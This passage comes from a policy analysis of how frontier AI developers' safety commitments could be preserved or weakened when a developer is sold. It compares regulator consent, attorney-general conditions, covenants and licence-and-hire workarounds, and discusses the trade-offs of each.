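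Consumer law covers safety frameworks less well than privacy policies. The FTC must show that a promise was likely to affect consumers' choices, and many of the people a framework protects have never used the product. In addition, a buyer can often revise a framework without breaking a promise.

### A regulator's consent before the sale

In the United States, nobody may transfer a nuclear reactor's licence, or control of the company that holds it, without first getting written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency checks whether the new owner has the skills and money to run the plant safely and eventually dismantle it. It gives public notice, and people with a direct interest can request a hearing. Safety appeared to improve after the reactor sales that Hausman studied, which needed this consent.

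The licence's conditions bind the new owner for as long as the licence lasts, and the owner needs NRC approval to change them. Operators also make "regulatory commitments", written promises to the agency that are not part of the licence and that operators can generally change without its approval. Most AI safety frameworks are closer to these commitments than to licence conditions, so an AI regulator would first have to turn the important parts of a framework into licence conditions.

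The United States has no licence for training frontier models, and creating one would require an act of Congress. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against relying on a central government regulator. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models.

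Ball's scheme could be adapted to sales by suspending a developer's certificate when control of the developer changes, until the private body has examined the new owner. The buyer would have a financial reason to keep good safeguards, because without a certificate it would lose the protection from lawsuits.

Giving a government the power to refuse sales could also make AI less safe, because the government could demand fewer limits on military use as a condition of approving a sale. This worry is realistic, since the Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for keeping such limits. A law could reduce the danger by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring the government to publish its reasons, and letting the companies appeal to a court.

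### Conditions set by an attorney general

State attorneys general already review sales of nonprofit hospitals, and many can set conditions. In California, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's written consent to sell a material part of its assets. Typical conditions require the buyer to keep an emergency department open or provide a certain amount of free care for several years.

Strict conditions can drive a buyer away. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved Prime Healthcare's purchase of a chain of six Catholic hospitals, but required Prime to keep important services at most of them for ten years. Prime withdrew and blamed the conditions. The chain found other backers but went bankrupt in 2018. A federal bankruptcy judge then let it sell two hospitals to a county free of the conditions Harris had set.

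The wording matters here as much as in a covenant. When the hospital company HCA bought Mission Health in North Carolina in 2019, it promised to keep certain services for ten years, and an independent monitor checked its compliance. The state's attorney general, Josh Stein, sued in December 2023, claiming HCA had not maintained emergency and cancer care as promised. HCA replied that the contract set no standard for quality of care. An AI developer's new owner could likewise keep a safety team in name while giving it too few people or too little computing power to do its work.

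OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware are the closest equivalent in AI. They have no fixed end date, but outsiders can check only part of what OpenAI does under them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the terms. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, including the duty to consider only its mission in safety decisions.

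In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable price. This kind of review depends on the state's authority over charities, so a legislature would have to extend it to cover a developer with no charitable owner.

### How licence-and-hire deals could avoid the rules

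All five designs could miss a licence-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection.

| Design | How a licence-and-hire deal could avoid it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans | Nobody makes an offer for the company | Require a statement from anyone who licenses a frontier model and hires a quarter of its research staff within a year |
| Covenant | The hiring company signs no merger agreement | Put the safety terms in the licence, and let the developer or an outsider end it after a breach |
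| Enforcement of old promises | The hiring company never made the promises | Apply them to the licensed model, whoever runs it |
| Regulator's consent | The developer keeps its own licence | Require a permit from anyone who trains or runs a frontier model |
| Attorney general's conditions | A non-exclusive licence and some resignations may not count as a sale of assets | Include large licences and group hiring in the definition of a sale |

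Companies could get around some of these fixes. If the threshold were a quarter of the research staff, a company could hire 24% and wait a year before hiring more. A permit for training frontier models would be harder to avoid, because the hiring company would need it no matter how it had recruited its researchers. No rule should stop individual researchers from changing jobs, and California generally refuses to enforce contracts that prevent this.

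Rules that covered only ordinary sales could make matters worse by encouraging more licence-and-hire deals, which leave the developer's commitments behind.

### Developers also weaken commitments without a sale

Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety commitments as an independent company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

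In May 2026, OpenAI instead kept its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and published a second document to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain calls the second document a watered-down version of the first. The new document omits OpenAI's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. It also applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. California can fine OpenAI for violating the new document, which makes it easier to enforce than the stronger Preparedness Framework.

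Critics of a sales rule could fairly object that it would make a buyer keep promises the seller was free to drop. A strict rule might also lead developers to weaken their policies just before a sale. The law could address both problems by letting the buyer change anything the seller could have changed, under the same procedure, and by requiring the published list to include all changes from the previous year.

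The drawback of this answer is that a buyer could weaken a voluntary framework as easily as Anthropic did. Lasting protection would require minimum standards for every developer, whether or not it is sold. Until those exist, a disclosure rule for sales would at least make a buyer explain its plans before it takes control.

### The buyer may be safer

A sale may improve safety if the buyer has more money for testing, better security or a stricter safety policy. DeepMind published a detailed safety framework under Google's ownership. Outside AI, heart attack deaths fell at German hospitals after they changed owners. A rule that delayed such a sale of an AI developer could leave its models less safe in the meantime, especially if the developer was running out of money.

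The rule could require approval only for changes that weaken a commitment, but it would not always be obvious which changes do. Suppose the seller spends three weeks testing for biological risks alone, while the buyer spends one week on each of four kinds of risk, including biological. The buyer's programme is a week longer and covers more risks, but it tests biological risks for only a third as long. An independent evaluator could compare the two programmes and publish the reasons for its conclusion. A developer close to bankruptcy would need an answer within days, so the rule should allow emergency sales with a review afterwards.

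### Commitments go out of date

OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework was 17 months old in September 2026 and still did not set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities, although OpenAI had already classified its Astra model as having critical hacking capabilities. A covenant that froze the framework would have left it without those safeguards.

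Laws also become outdated quickly. Ball points out that many legal thresholds written before reasoning models existed failed to cover them, even though they were clearly among the most capable systems. He recommends regulating the company, including all its models and practices, because a definition based on the company is likely to last longer than one based on a type of model.

A covenant could similarly protect the way decisions are made. The buyer could replace any test if an independent evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as protective. The covenant could expire after three years, by which time the buyer would probably be training quite different models.

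Flexible terms can also cause disputes. Ben & Jerry's could update its goals as long as they stayed consistent with its "historical social mission". The independent directors thought this covered their decision about Israel. Fried and Reiter disagree, because the listed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. A safety covenant would need an arbitrator who could settle such disagreements within weeks, before the buyer released the model in dispute.

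### Harder exits may deter investors

Investors in a young company often hope to sell it. Suppose they think a developer has a 40% chance of being sold, and that a safety rule would lower the sale price by 5%. If the developer would be worth about the same whether or not it was sold, the rule would reduce its expected value by 2%, which would probably deter few investors. If a regulator could block the sale, the loss could be much larger and harder to predict.

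Unusual safety arrangements have not kept investors away from the leading developers. OpenAI once advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" but still raised billions. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, when its Trust already had the right to choose a majority of the board.

Smaller developers have less bargaining power. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded AI companies, and Gioino notes that neither company adopted mission guardians. One possible reason is that guardians would have made it harder to raise money. A law would affect these companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could start by requiring disclosure from all frontier developers and reserve stricter conditions for those with the most dangerous models.

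### Guardians can damage their own mission

Fried and Reiter call the danger that guardians will hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians want the "Ben & Jerry's risk." The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales in the occupied territory, but Zinger ended up with permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, after which some of the researchers most concerned about safety left and started companies that could compete with OpenAI.

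Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and both are open to other explanations. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the Israel announcement, but it also published disappointing financial results around then. Its chief executive later announced his retirement, but a Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links his exit to a failed deal involving GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. At OpenAI, the independent review did not attribute Altman's dismissal to a safety dispute, and nobody knows how the company would have developed if the directors had kept him. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

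The risk is still a good reason to give guardians a narrow job. For example, they could be allowed to veto any weakening of a listed safety commitment, but not to add new goals or run the business.

Fried and Reiter think that a stockholder kill switch like Anthropic's reduces the risk. This can work while a company has many stockholders, but after a full acquisition the buyer would hold every share and could remove the guardians on its first day. Guardians who are supposed to outlast a sale need a different check, such as a court that can remove them for exceeding their powers.
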